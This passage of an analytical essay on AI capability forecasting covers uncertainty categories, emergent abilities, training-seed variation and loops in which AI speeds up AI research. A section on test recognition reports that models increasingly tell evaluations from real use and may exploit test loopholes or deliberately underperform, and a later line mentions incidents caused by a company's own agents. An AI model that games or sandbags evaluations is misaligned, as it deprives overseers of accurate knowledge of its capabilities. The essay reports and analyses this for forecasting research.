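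The result was a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050, with a median of 2029 and an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI did not rank the inputs, but the scaling law suggests that the length of text matters a great deal. For a perfect judge, text ten times as long requires the model's remaining reducible error to be ten times smaller. With the central exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, that takes 10^(1/0.34 + 1/0.28), or about three million, times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency triples each year, that increase would take about five and a half years. Epoch AI's later adjustments reduce this effect, but the text length, which came from a staff poll, can still move the date by years.

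Anyone reproducing those dates should use the published code rather than the technical appendix, which still lists the spending-growth distribution that Epoch AI replaced in October 2023.

Sarma and colleagues say that the results of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI speeds up AI research, depend mostly on how fast and how far AI can take over research tasks. They also note that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's.

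Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links investment in AI to automation and economic output. An imaginary planner chooses how much society invests, and an optional module makes the planner unsure how much work AI will eventually automate. The planner considers several possible automation curves that begin identically. All but one level off before full automation, and the planner rules out each of those once automation passes that curve's ceiling.

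For example, suppose the planner gives a 50% chance to full automation, 30% to a ceiling at 60% of tasks and 20% to a ceiling at 30% of tasks. Once AI has automated more than 30% of tasks, the planner can rule out the lowest ceiling, and the chance of full automation rises to 50/80, or 62.5%. Until then, the planner cannot tell from the data which curve is right. The module shows how doubt can make investors more cautious, but it does not forecast whether automation will stall, because Epoch AI assumes that the full-automation curve is the true one.

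GATE also lets users set its parameters to their 5th percentile, median or 95th percentile values. The outer settings can give a range much wider than a 90% range of outcomes, though they are easy to mistake for one. For example, if four independent, normally distributed parameters contribute equally to a result and all are at their 5th percentile, the result is 3.3 standard deviations from the centre. The chance of a more extreme result in that direction is about one in 2,000.

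The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, the successor to the one behind *AI 2027*, represents part of the structural uncertainty as a parameter. This constant sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the last, so a simulation can cover slowing, steady and accelerating curves. But the constant's distribution then serves the same purpose as weights on separate models, and past data do little to determine it.

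### Whether to weight rival models

Forecasters disagree about whether to give rival models probabilities at all. Dietze suggests averaging several models by the probability that each has the right form. The combined variance is then

Var(Y) = Σ wᵢVᵢ + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

wᵢ is the weight of model i, Vᵢ is its own variance, μᵢ is its prediction and μ is the weighted average of the predictions. The second sum is the structural part. In the small model, giving the 131-day trend a weight of 60% and the other two 20% each would reduce the structural variance from 0.84t² to 0.51t².

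Past performance is an obvious basis for the weights. Hawkins and Sutton gave more weight to climate models that reproduced the observed warming up to 2000, though this hardly changed their results. When Lehner and colleagues applied similar weights to newer models, uncertainty fell and the two generations of models agreed more closely.

Such weights make sense only if models that fit the past well also predict the future well. In climate models, recent warming helps predict later warming. Lehner and colleagues cite correlations of 0.53 in the older generation of models and 0.79 in the newer one, so recent warming accounts for about 28% and 62% of the variation in the models' long-term trends. AI forecasters have much weaker grounds for such weights, because an exponential and an S-curve with a distant ceiling can fit the same history almost equally well.

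Sarma and colleagues prefer to build scenarios from forecasts rather than average them. They group experts by how they think AI will develop. One group expects larger versions of current systems to reach AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another thinks that deep learning, the basis of current systems, needs new ideas or may even need to be replaced, and its forecasts for AGI range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. A third group may accept early dates for capability but expects the economy to change slowly.

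Averaging these views could produce a date around 2040 that few of the experts expect, and it would mix forecasts of capability with forecasts of economic change. Sarma and colleagues instead want planners to test their policies against each view and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. For example, they say the assumptions behind the later dates would be undermined if an AI system could complete, without help, software projects that last several weeks. Four scenarios for 2030, developed in collaboration with the OECD, similarly cover separate paths, from a plateau to rapid acceleration.

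Refusing to assign weights to scenarios avoids false precision but still requires judgement. Someone has to choose the scenarios, and a calculation can weight them implicitly. Lehner and colleagues stress that emissions scenarios have no probabilities, yet the usual formula for scenario uncertainty weights them equally. An official who spends most of a budget preparing for early AGI also gives that scenario considerable weight, even without stating a number.

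Publishing each model's results before combining them seems better, because readers can then apply their own weights. A single average is still useful when a decision requires one probability, provided the forecaster states the weights and shows how much changing them affects the average.

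## Learned skills, and where the four kinds run together

A variance partition works only if the model represents each uncertainty, which is easier to arrange for climate than for AI. Climate modellers write the equations for air, water and heat, then estimate the constants in them. AI developers write the code that trains a network, but they don't write its skills, which it learns as training adjusts billions of numbers called weights.

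Doubt about a network's skills differs from parametric uncertainty, although researchers also call the network's weights parameters. A developer knows every weight exactly, because the network is stored as a file of them, but still has to test the network to find out what it can do. The weights look most like what Walker and colleagues call calibrated parameters, which modellers choose so that a model's output matches past data. However, the weights are part of the AI system being forecast, and each new system has new ones, while constants such as s in the small model describe how capability changes from one system to the next.

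### Sudden gains

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance as training compute grew and then rose well above it. GPT-3 models, for example, could add and subtract three-digit numbers only once training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and four- and five-digit numbers only at about 3 × 10²³. Nobody could have predicted these gains by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores, because those scores were flat.

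When scores stay flat as compute grows, researchers can also blame the wrong cause. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance with up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the problem and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM then beat chance with the same basic design and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times as much compute, which is only one more year of scaling if compute grows fivefold a year.

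The scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, either. One method of training models to follow written instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at about 10²³ FLOP. Another team soon got similar behaviour from smaller models of a different design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule produces many of these jumps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a system passes only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right independently with probability p, its chance of passing is p²⁰.

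| Accuracy per step | Expected wrong steps in 20 | Chance that all 20 are right | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% | 3 |
| 90% | 2 | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 69 |

From the second row to the last, accuracy per step rises by nine points and the pass rate by 70. Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to scaling laws. If a model with N parameters has a per-token loss of (N/c)^α, where α is negative, it gets one token right with probability exp(−(N/c)^α) and L tokens in a row with probability exp(−L(N/c)^α). When L is large, a smooth fall in loss produces a steep rise in the pass rate.

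They tested this on arithmetic with four sizes of GPT-3. When they counted wrong digits instead of wholly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with size. Even the smallest model beat chance when they still required wholly correct answers but added more questions. Short tests can miss low success rates. A system with a 1.2% chance of passing each question scores zero on a 100-question test almost a third of the time.

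Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, and none otherwise. Google's LaMDA models no longer showed jumps under the Brier score, the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer. The researchers could also create sudden "abilities" in small image networks by choosing a strict enough rule. They claimed that some of the published examples come from the choice of measure, but did not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

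Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss fell steadily while scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise.

The 20-step calculation also assumes that steps are independent and equally hard, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real steps are not independent. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If steps were independent and equally hard, the 80% horizon would be about 5 hours 9 minutes. Failures probably cluster in certain tasks, some of which are short but hard.

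The target partly determines whether the surprise is structural or lies in the measure. If a customer needs all 20 steps done correctly, the jump from 36% to 82% is real and valuable. A forecaster can predict it by forecasting p and raising it to the 20th power. Someone who extrapolates the pass rate directly is using the wrong curve, which is a structural error, although revealing it takes a finer measure. The time horizon avoids much of the problem because, on these assumptions, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

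Finer measures do not remove every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests during training. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

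*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages of calculation in a network. Changing the scoring rule cannot remove this threshold. The threshold may matter less for systems that write out their reasoning, since they can spread a long calculation over many passes through the network.

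The dispute has lasted partly because people define emergence differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it looks sudden on a pass-or-fail measure but gradual on a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Forecasters have to allow for some real thresholds even if the definition remains unsettled. These thresholds create structural uncertainty in the full sense, because tests of models below a threshold may give no sign that it exists.

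### Differences between training runs

Before training starts, software fills the network with random numbers and shuffles the data. Both depend on a number called the random seed. Most studies of scaling train one model at each size, so they cannot show how much the result depends on the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one network at each size would probably see only the jump.

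Single-layer networks never succeeded at the longer numbers. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, although most runs of that size still failed. The split between successful and failed runs remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation.

To test something closer to a real language model without a full training run, they took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and reset part of its final layers to random values. They continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some runs learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others scored close to zero. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same mixture, every run scored around chance or better.

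Zhao and colleagues overstate the earlier BIG-Bench analysis when they cite it as showing that 8% of the sudden gains remain sudden under better measures. Schaeffer and colleagues found that slightly less than 8% appeared under other scoring rules, which can also be non-linear.

A forecast of a skill like this needs both the probability q that a training run produces the skill and the score of a model that has it. If n developers each train one model and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one model has the skill is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 30% and five developers, that chance is 83%. Because the small model follows the best public system, luck in any single run affects its forecast less than it would affect a forecast about one company.

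Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found much less variation in ordinary language-model training. They compared 50 runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average scores were similar across seeds except for two outliers, both runs at the largest size in which the loss spiked during training.

Models with similar scores still gave different answers to many questions. On two science tests, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5 between seeds. If two models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on five questions in eight.

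Van der Wal and colleagues accurately call the seed an initial condition, since it sets the state from which training starts. Unlike a meteorologist, who can measure the atmosphere only approximately, a developer knows the seed exactly but still cannot tell what it will lead to without training the model. Using statistics of the weights, van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict a run's final performance only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

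In a capability forecast, the seed of a future run is therefore process error, because the run could turn out badly even if the starting level, compute, constants and curve were all right. After the run, the seed's effect becomes part of the next forecast's starting level, which testers can measure. The probability q is a constant that researchers can estimate from repeated runs, so doubt about q is parametric. The same source of variation can fall into different categories depending on when the forecast is made and which quantity the forecaster asks about.

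It is unclear how much this matters for frontier systems. By the 6ND formula, each of the 410-million-parameter runs took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the largest publicly known run, Grok 4's, took about 700,000 times as much. The small-scale evidence is mixed. The larger Qwen model was more consistent than the smaller one, but the outliers in *PolyPythias* appeared only at the largest size. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run could go back to an earlier saved copy if it saw the loss spike.

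Luck probably matters more for the date of a particular new skill than for an average over hundreds of tasks. If luck raised or lowered a new system's time horizon by a factor of 1.5, the date in the small model would move 77 days earlier or later. This shift would not grow with the length of the forecast if each new system's luck were independent of the last one's.

### A state that is more than one number

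The small model describes capability with a single number, H. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) called the performance of leading systems "jagged". These systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks.

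An average can hide the skill that limits a system. Suppose a job needs five skills, and a system's horizons for them are 100, 50, 20, 16 and 2 hours. Their geometric mean is 20 hours, but if the job needs every skill at the same level, the 2-hour skill sets the limit. If all five horizons grow with the usual doubling time of 131 days, the weakest reaches any given level 435 days after the average does. That delay may be shorter if developers work on the weakest skill directly, or longer if that skill improves more slowly than the rest.

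Forecasting each skill separately would deal with this, but it would require estimating a starting level and a growth rate for each skill. There may be too few long tasks to estimate even one horizon well, so estimating five could easily add more parametric uncertainty than it removes in structural uncertainty.

The choice of test can also change what developers build, because companies compete on published benchmarks and can train their models for similar questions. Sarma and colleagues list this optimisation pressure among the reasons benchmarks lose their value, and add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

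Growing pressure to train towards the tests is worse for a forecast than a constant bias, because it also distorts the growth rate. Suppose 0.3 of the 2.79 measured doublings a year came from such training. Real growth would be 2.49 doublings a year, and the one-month horizon would arrive after 496 days instead of 443. The error in the forecaster's growth constant would come entirely from measurement.

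A system that recognises a test can also perform differently on it than in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that signs of such recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases in one experimental run. One run is weak evidence of how common this is, but by 2026 Bengio and colleagues had found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real-world use. They warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

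Recognising 2% of the tasks in a capability test could change a model's score by up to 2 percentage points, and recognising 20.6% could change it by up to 20.6. The score may rise if the model uses a loophole in the test, or fall if it does less than it can. Some cases of recognition may also show no signs that testers can see.

A bias well within that limit would matter. Suppose Mythos Preview succeeded at 16-hour tasks 50% of the time in tests but would do so 60% of the time in ordinary use. Given how steeply METR's figures imply that success falls with task length, its real horizon would be about 26 hours. That would bring every date in the small model forward by 90 days.

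This resembles initial-condition uncertainty because it concerns what today's system can do, but more testing, the usual remedy for that kind, may not reduce it. If the system also recognises the new tests, they will make the estimate more precise without correcting its error. Testers would need tasks that resemble ordinary use more closely, or records of ordinary use.

### Categories without sharp edges

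Climate models have similar problems. They cannot simulate every cloud, so modellers use simplified formulas for clouds and adjust the constants until the results match observations. The adjusted constants can then compensate for a fault in a formula and hide it. Walker and colleagues suggest testing a model on new data, because a good fit to past data can hide uncertainty about its constants. Hawkins and Sutton's partition was useful even though it did not separate structural from parametric uncertainty.

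Walker and colleagues also allowed an uncertainty to fall into more than one category. They expected a single input to contain some uncertainty that probabilities can describe and some that only scenarios can. They offered their table of locations, levels and natures as a checklist for framing the problem, running the model and peer review, when outsiders might notice something the modellers had missed. They noted that the entries describe an issue only at one moment and will change with new information. For example, a training run's luck moves from process error to starting level when the run ends.

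The four kinds can overlap and still be useful, as long as the sorting doesn't lead to a bad decision. For the 20-step task, it hardly matters whether the forecaster calls the surprise structural or blames the measure, because the remedy in both cases is to score the steps separately. Calling a future seed an initial condition is more harmful, because it suggests measuring today's systems better, which would not help. Calling test recognition an initial condition is also misleading, because it suggests running more of the same tests.

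### Two ways to change the scheme

One option is to add process error and measurement as categories of their own. The forecast then needs a second equation, for the reading Z that a test gives when the true level is Y:

Zₜ = Yₜ + bₜ + ηₜ

Here b is a bias shared by the readings at a given date, and η is the random error in each reading. Chance variation between training runs is part of ε, the process error in Dietze's equation. The effects of training towards benchmarks and of models recognizing tests are part of b, which can drift over time.

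Separating ε from η is difficult with short records. Suppose the true level rises by a fixed amount plus ε from one system to the next, b stays constant, and all the errors are independent. A reading that is too high makes the latest gain look large and the next one small. Measurement error therefore produces a negative correlation between successive gains:

r = −Var(η) / (Var(ε) + 2Var(η))

The correlation is zero if all the scatter is process error and −0.5 if it is all measurement error. Ge and colleagues used 15 leading models, which give 14 gains, so the estimated correlation would have a standard error of about 0.27. That is barely precise enough to distinguish the two extremes, let alone identify a mixture. Testing one system on many different sets of tasks estimates η more directly, but cannot reveal a bias that all the tests share.

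The other option is to sort uncertainties by whether anyone can reduce them, which Walker and colleagues treat as part of an uncertainty's nature. This directly addresses where to focus effort, but on its own it is too coarse for planning the work, for the same reason that the epistemic category is too coarse.

The border also depends on money and access. A company that can afford ten training runs can estimate q and release the best of the ten, while an outsider can only treat the result as chance. Walker and colleagues cite a review that found that the choice between the two categories is often a matter of convenience and judgement.

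| Source of uncertainty | Closest of the four kinds | With process error and measurement added | Who could reduce it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring of long tasks | Structural | Measurement | Testers, by scoring steps separately |
| A skill that needs a minimum network size | Structural | Structural | Developers, by testing many sizes |
| The seed of a future training run | Initial-condition | Process error | Developers that can afford repeated runs |
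| Uneven skills | Initial-condition | Initial-condition, with a level for each skill | Testers, with separate tests for each skill |
| Training towards benchmarks | Parametric | Measurement | Testers, with new and private tasks |
| Recognition of tests | Initial-condition | Measurement | Testers and developers, with evidence from ordinary use |

Adding the two categories seems better than replacing the four kinds, because it changes the label in four of the six rows, and each new label points to more suitable work. The last column is still worth keeping, since forecasters often cannot do that work themselves. For example, an outside forecaster who cannot repeat a training run can still ask the developer how many runs it made before choosing the model it released.

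## When AI speeds up AI research

A driving force is supposed to act on a system from outside, as rain acts on a forest. Spending, chips and researchers' working hours count as driving forces only if they do not depend on how capable AI already is. Once AI systems do part of the research that improves AI, capability becomes one of its own drivers, and the distinction between state and driving force no longer holds.

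Ecologists have long argued about this problem in animal populations, asking whether a population depends more on its own density, an endogenous (internal) factor, or on exogenous (external) factors such as the weather. An endogenous driver makes the growth rate depend on the system's current state. In the small model, the horizon grows by 2.79 doublings a year whether it is 16 hours or 1,000 hours. With feedback, the growth rate would differ between those two horizons.

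### Starting errors that fade or grow

Under Dietze's stability condition, an error in a forecast's starting state fades if the next state's sensitivity to the present one is below one, and grows exponentially if it is above one. In the small model, this sensitivity is exactly one.

On the earlier accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first n doublings take 1,310 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) days. Two forecasters might accept this curve but disagree about the horizon of today's best system, with one estimating 16 hours and the other 32. The second forecaster therefore places the system one doubling along the curve, where the next doubling takes about 118 days.

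| Each doubling takes | Gap at the start | Gap after 786 days | Gap after 1,048 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 1 doubling | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| The same time | 1 doubling | 1 | 1 |
| 10% less than the last | 1 doubling | 2.7 | 6.6 |

On the accelerating curve, the formula gives an infinite horizon at 1,310 days for the first forecaster and 1,179 for the second. No real system can have an infinite horizon, so the formula must fail before then, and probably much earlier. By day 1,048, the second forecaster's horizon would be about 30,000 working years, and nobody has a task that long to test it with.

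The two forecasters still disagree by 131 days about when the horizon will reach a month or a year, because the second is always that far ahead on the same curve. That gap can widen or narrow if growth also depends on the calendar, for example because new data centres open on a fixed schedule. Feedback therefore increases the error in forecasts of the level on a given date more than the error in forecasts of when a given level will be reached.

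Acceleration also changes which uncertainty dominates. In the steady model, uncertainty about today's horizon contributes a variance of 0.47 squared doublings at any date. On the accelerating curve, a small starting error grows to five times its size after 1,048 days, so its variance grows 25 times, to about 12. That is more than the steady model's total variance from all four kinds of uncertainty at that date. With acceleration, better measurement of today's systems would therefore improve long forecasts too.

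### How strong the loop has to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out when such a loop sustains acceleration without growth in human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. They express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities.

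Their basic model has two loops. In the first, existing methods make new discoveries easier or harder. In the second, better methods produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better methods. If the strengths of the two loops add up to one, efficiency grows exponentially. If the sum is below one, growth slows down unless outside inputs keep rising, and if it is above one, growth speeds up. This boundary is the same as Dietze's when a forecaster measures efficiency in doublings, because a lead in efficiency then widens only if the sum is above one.

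To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it as a product of three numbers, which must exceed one:

- The return to research effort is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- Capability rises by about 6.5 points on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, when efficiency grows 2.7-fold.
- The gain in research effort per ECI point is the number nobody has measured properly. It would have to be at least 15%, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

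Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the productivity gain per point from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when productivity gains from AI were not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56. The researchers therefore judge the loops "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they think the loops are strengthening.

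That verdict depends on numbers that are still in dispute. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of pre-training, while the later Epoch AI newsletter guessed tenfold for all stages of training. A METR survey of technical workers found productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure. Combining these gives a wide range of loop strengths:

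| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The bottom right figure is above one. It is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and because faster work on individual tasks does not speed up the rest of research equally. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. The judgement that the loop is still too weak seems slightly more likely to be right than wrong. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

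A loop below the threshold still amplifies the effect of outside research inputs on algorithmic progress. If its strength, k, stays constant, faster growth in those inputs eventually speeds up progress by 1/(1 − k) times as much as it would without the loop. That multiple is 2.3 for k = 0.56 and 5 for k = 0.8. It rises more steeply as k approaches one, so the same small error in k produces a larger error in the forecast.

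### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

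This figure describes who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% had taken 26% of the time and now took none, while the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the overall gain. Anthropic has already run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

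Anthropic's own estimate is more cautious. Its August 2026 risk report found that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The separate estimates that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7 or 1.9 measure how quickly its models improved, whatever the cause, so more compute or new training methods could explain part of the speedup.

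Staff surveys are a weak basis for estimating how much AI speeds up research. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR warned that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

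OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. A company chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This spending shows that researchers find agents useful, but it is an input to research and can rise without leading to more discoveries.

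Naam reads the same company's results on its own research tasks as flat, which counts against a strong feedback loop. But his reading covers one set of tasks at one company, and flat results on whole tasks don't rule out a loop in which AI makes people faster at tasks it can't finish alone.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, offers a check that does not depend on the companies. So far, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. People would have gained about four percentage points for that money, but the AI models made only small contributions.

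For now, the evidence supports a real but moderate speed-up. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be at the start of an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. Figures since then show much heavier use of AI in research, but they don't show that discovery has become faster. Sarma and colleagues add that growing automation may be needed just to keep up the present pace.

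### Bottlenecks in compute, experiments and data

A feedback loop can also weaken over time, because AI improves some inputs to research but not others. Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If AI supplied ten times as much research labour and computing power stayed the same, the result would depend on how well labour can replace computing power. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of each, the extra labour achieves nothing. If research effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing power, it rises 3.2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well one can replace the other from past prices was inconclusive, so the argument about bottlenecks also lacks its central number.

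AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that training needs. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, an acceleration that ends when the neglected process uses most of the compute. Hard ceilings have a similar effect. For example, code that runs chips at 50% of their capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

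*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the first harvest is quick but is a poor guide to how fast the robot will pick the rest. Rapid early gains from research agents are therefore weak evidence for a lasting acceleration.

Training compute could also be a bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains from new methods appeared only at large scale. In an extreme version of this finding, which Cunningham and colleagues write as C = min(A, T) × T, capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A only until A exceeds training compute T. Beyond that point, better algorithms add nothing until training compute grows. But researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because their companies kept building larger models. If compute stopped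 growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that don't need more compute.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that a lack of data would limit what automated research can achieve. Nobody becomes good at most things without practice, it argues, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise, which in most cases do not exist. It adds that simulations would not fill the gap, partly because automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand. This is a serious objection to forecasts of AI that can do everything. It matters less for the small model, whose target is software, where a computer can often check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that an acceleration in such easily checked skills is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also allow that progress in narrow skills could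 spread to others, for instance if an AI researcher found a way for models to learn from much less data.

### The slower loop through people

Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which developers spend on computing power to build still better models. Cunningham and colleagues left this feedback loop out of their calibration, partly because it is slower than the one through research.

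Leaving out the revenue loop could change the answer. They estimate that AI companies' revenue grows around threefold a year, and the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year, so each point corresponds to 8% more revenue. If spending on compute rises in proportion to revenue, and capability responds to compute as it does to efficiency, this loop has a strength of about 0.5. Their extended model adds the strengths of the loops, and with 0.56 for the research loop, the total is slightly above one. Both figures are generous, since the first attributes all revenue growth to capability and the second relies on Anthropic's survey, so this does not show that AI has passed the threshold. But the combined loops may pass it even if neither does alone.

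Forecasts are part of this slower loop. Sarma and colleagues point to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chip makers adopted it as a shared timetable, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that fell behind that pace would lose ground. Optimistic AI forecasts can attract money and talent in the same way, and pessimistic ones can drive them away.

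A forecaster can allow for this effect in principle. Suppose the horizon would grow by 2.4 doublings a year if nobody published a forecast, and that each doubling a year in a published forecast attracts enough investment to add another 0.2 doublings a year. If the forecaster publishes 2.4, growth will be 2.88. The forecast that comes true is 2.4/(1 − 0.2), or 3 doublings a year. In practice, nobody knows the size of the effect, and investors read many forecasts at once. A forecast that helped to bring about its own result deserves less credit for accuracy than one that nobody acted on.

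Alarm about AI can slow its development. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents that its own agents had caused, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of the year. Even the expectation of a fast loop has led to resistance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted a statement in which senior staff at the leading AI companies ask the American government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

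Reactions of this kind narrow the relative gap between fast and slow progress. Suppose each doubling of the horizon brings a 10% chance of a six-month stop in the growth of training compute, which would delay later dates by about 108 days. The average delay is then about 11 days per doubling. That is 12% of the doubling time if progress is fast (89 days per doubling), but less than 6% if it is slow (196 days).

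### Putting the loop in the model or conditioning on it

A modeller can move the driver inside the model. For the small model, this takes one more constant:

dh/dt = s(c + a × mˣ)

Here h is the logarithm of the horizon, x is the number of doublings since the start, and m is the factor by which each doubling multiplies the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Setting m = 1 gives the original model. Values above one mean that AI speeds up research, and values below one mean that discoveries get harder faster than AI can compensate.

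| Effect of each doubling on algorithmic progress | m | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 0.9 | 474 days | 2.8 years |
| None | 1 | 443 days | 2.5 years |
| 10% faster | 1.1 | 414 days | 2.2 years |
| 25% faster | 1.25 | 374 days | 1.7 years |

The one-month dates span 100 days, much less than the 353 days that come from uncertainty about today's horizon. A modeller forecasting about a year ahead can therefore reasonably leave out the loop, but it becomes hard to ignore in longer forecasts. With m = 1.25 the horizon becomes infinite after 2.4 years, so the modeller also has to add a limit, such as a term for experimental compute. There are few data on either m or that limit. Epoch AI's GATE model also determines investment within the model, which requires still more assumptions.

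The alternative is to keep the driver outside the model and condition the forecast on it, as in "if AI makes research no more than twice as fast before 2029, then...". Such a forecast needs no value for m, and readers can see when its condition has failed. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar trigger, in which forecasters should revisit the assumptions behind later dates if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26% uses a different definition, but it rose from under 1% in six months, so a forecaster who adopts such a trigger should check it every month or two.

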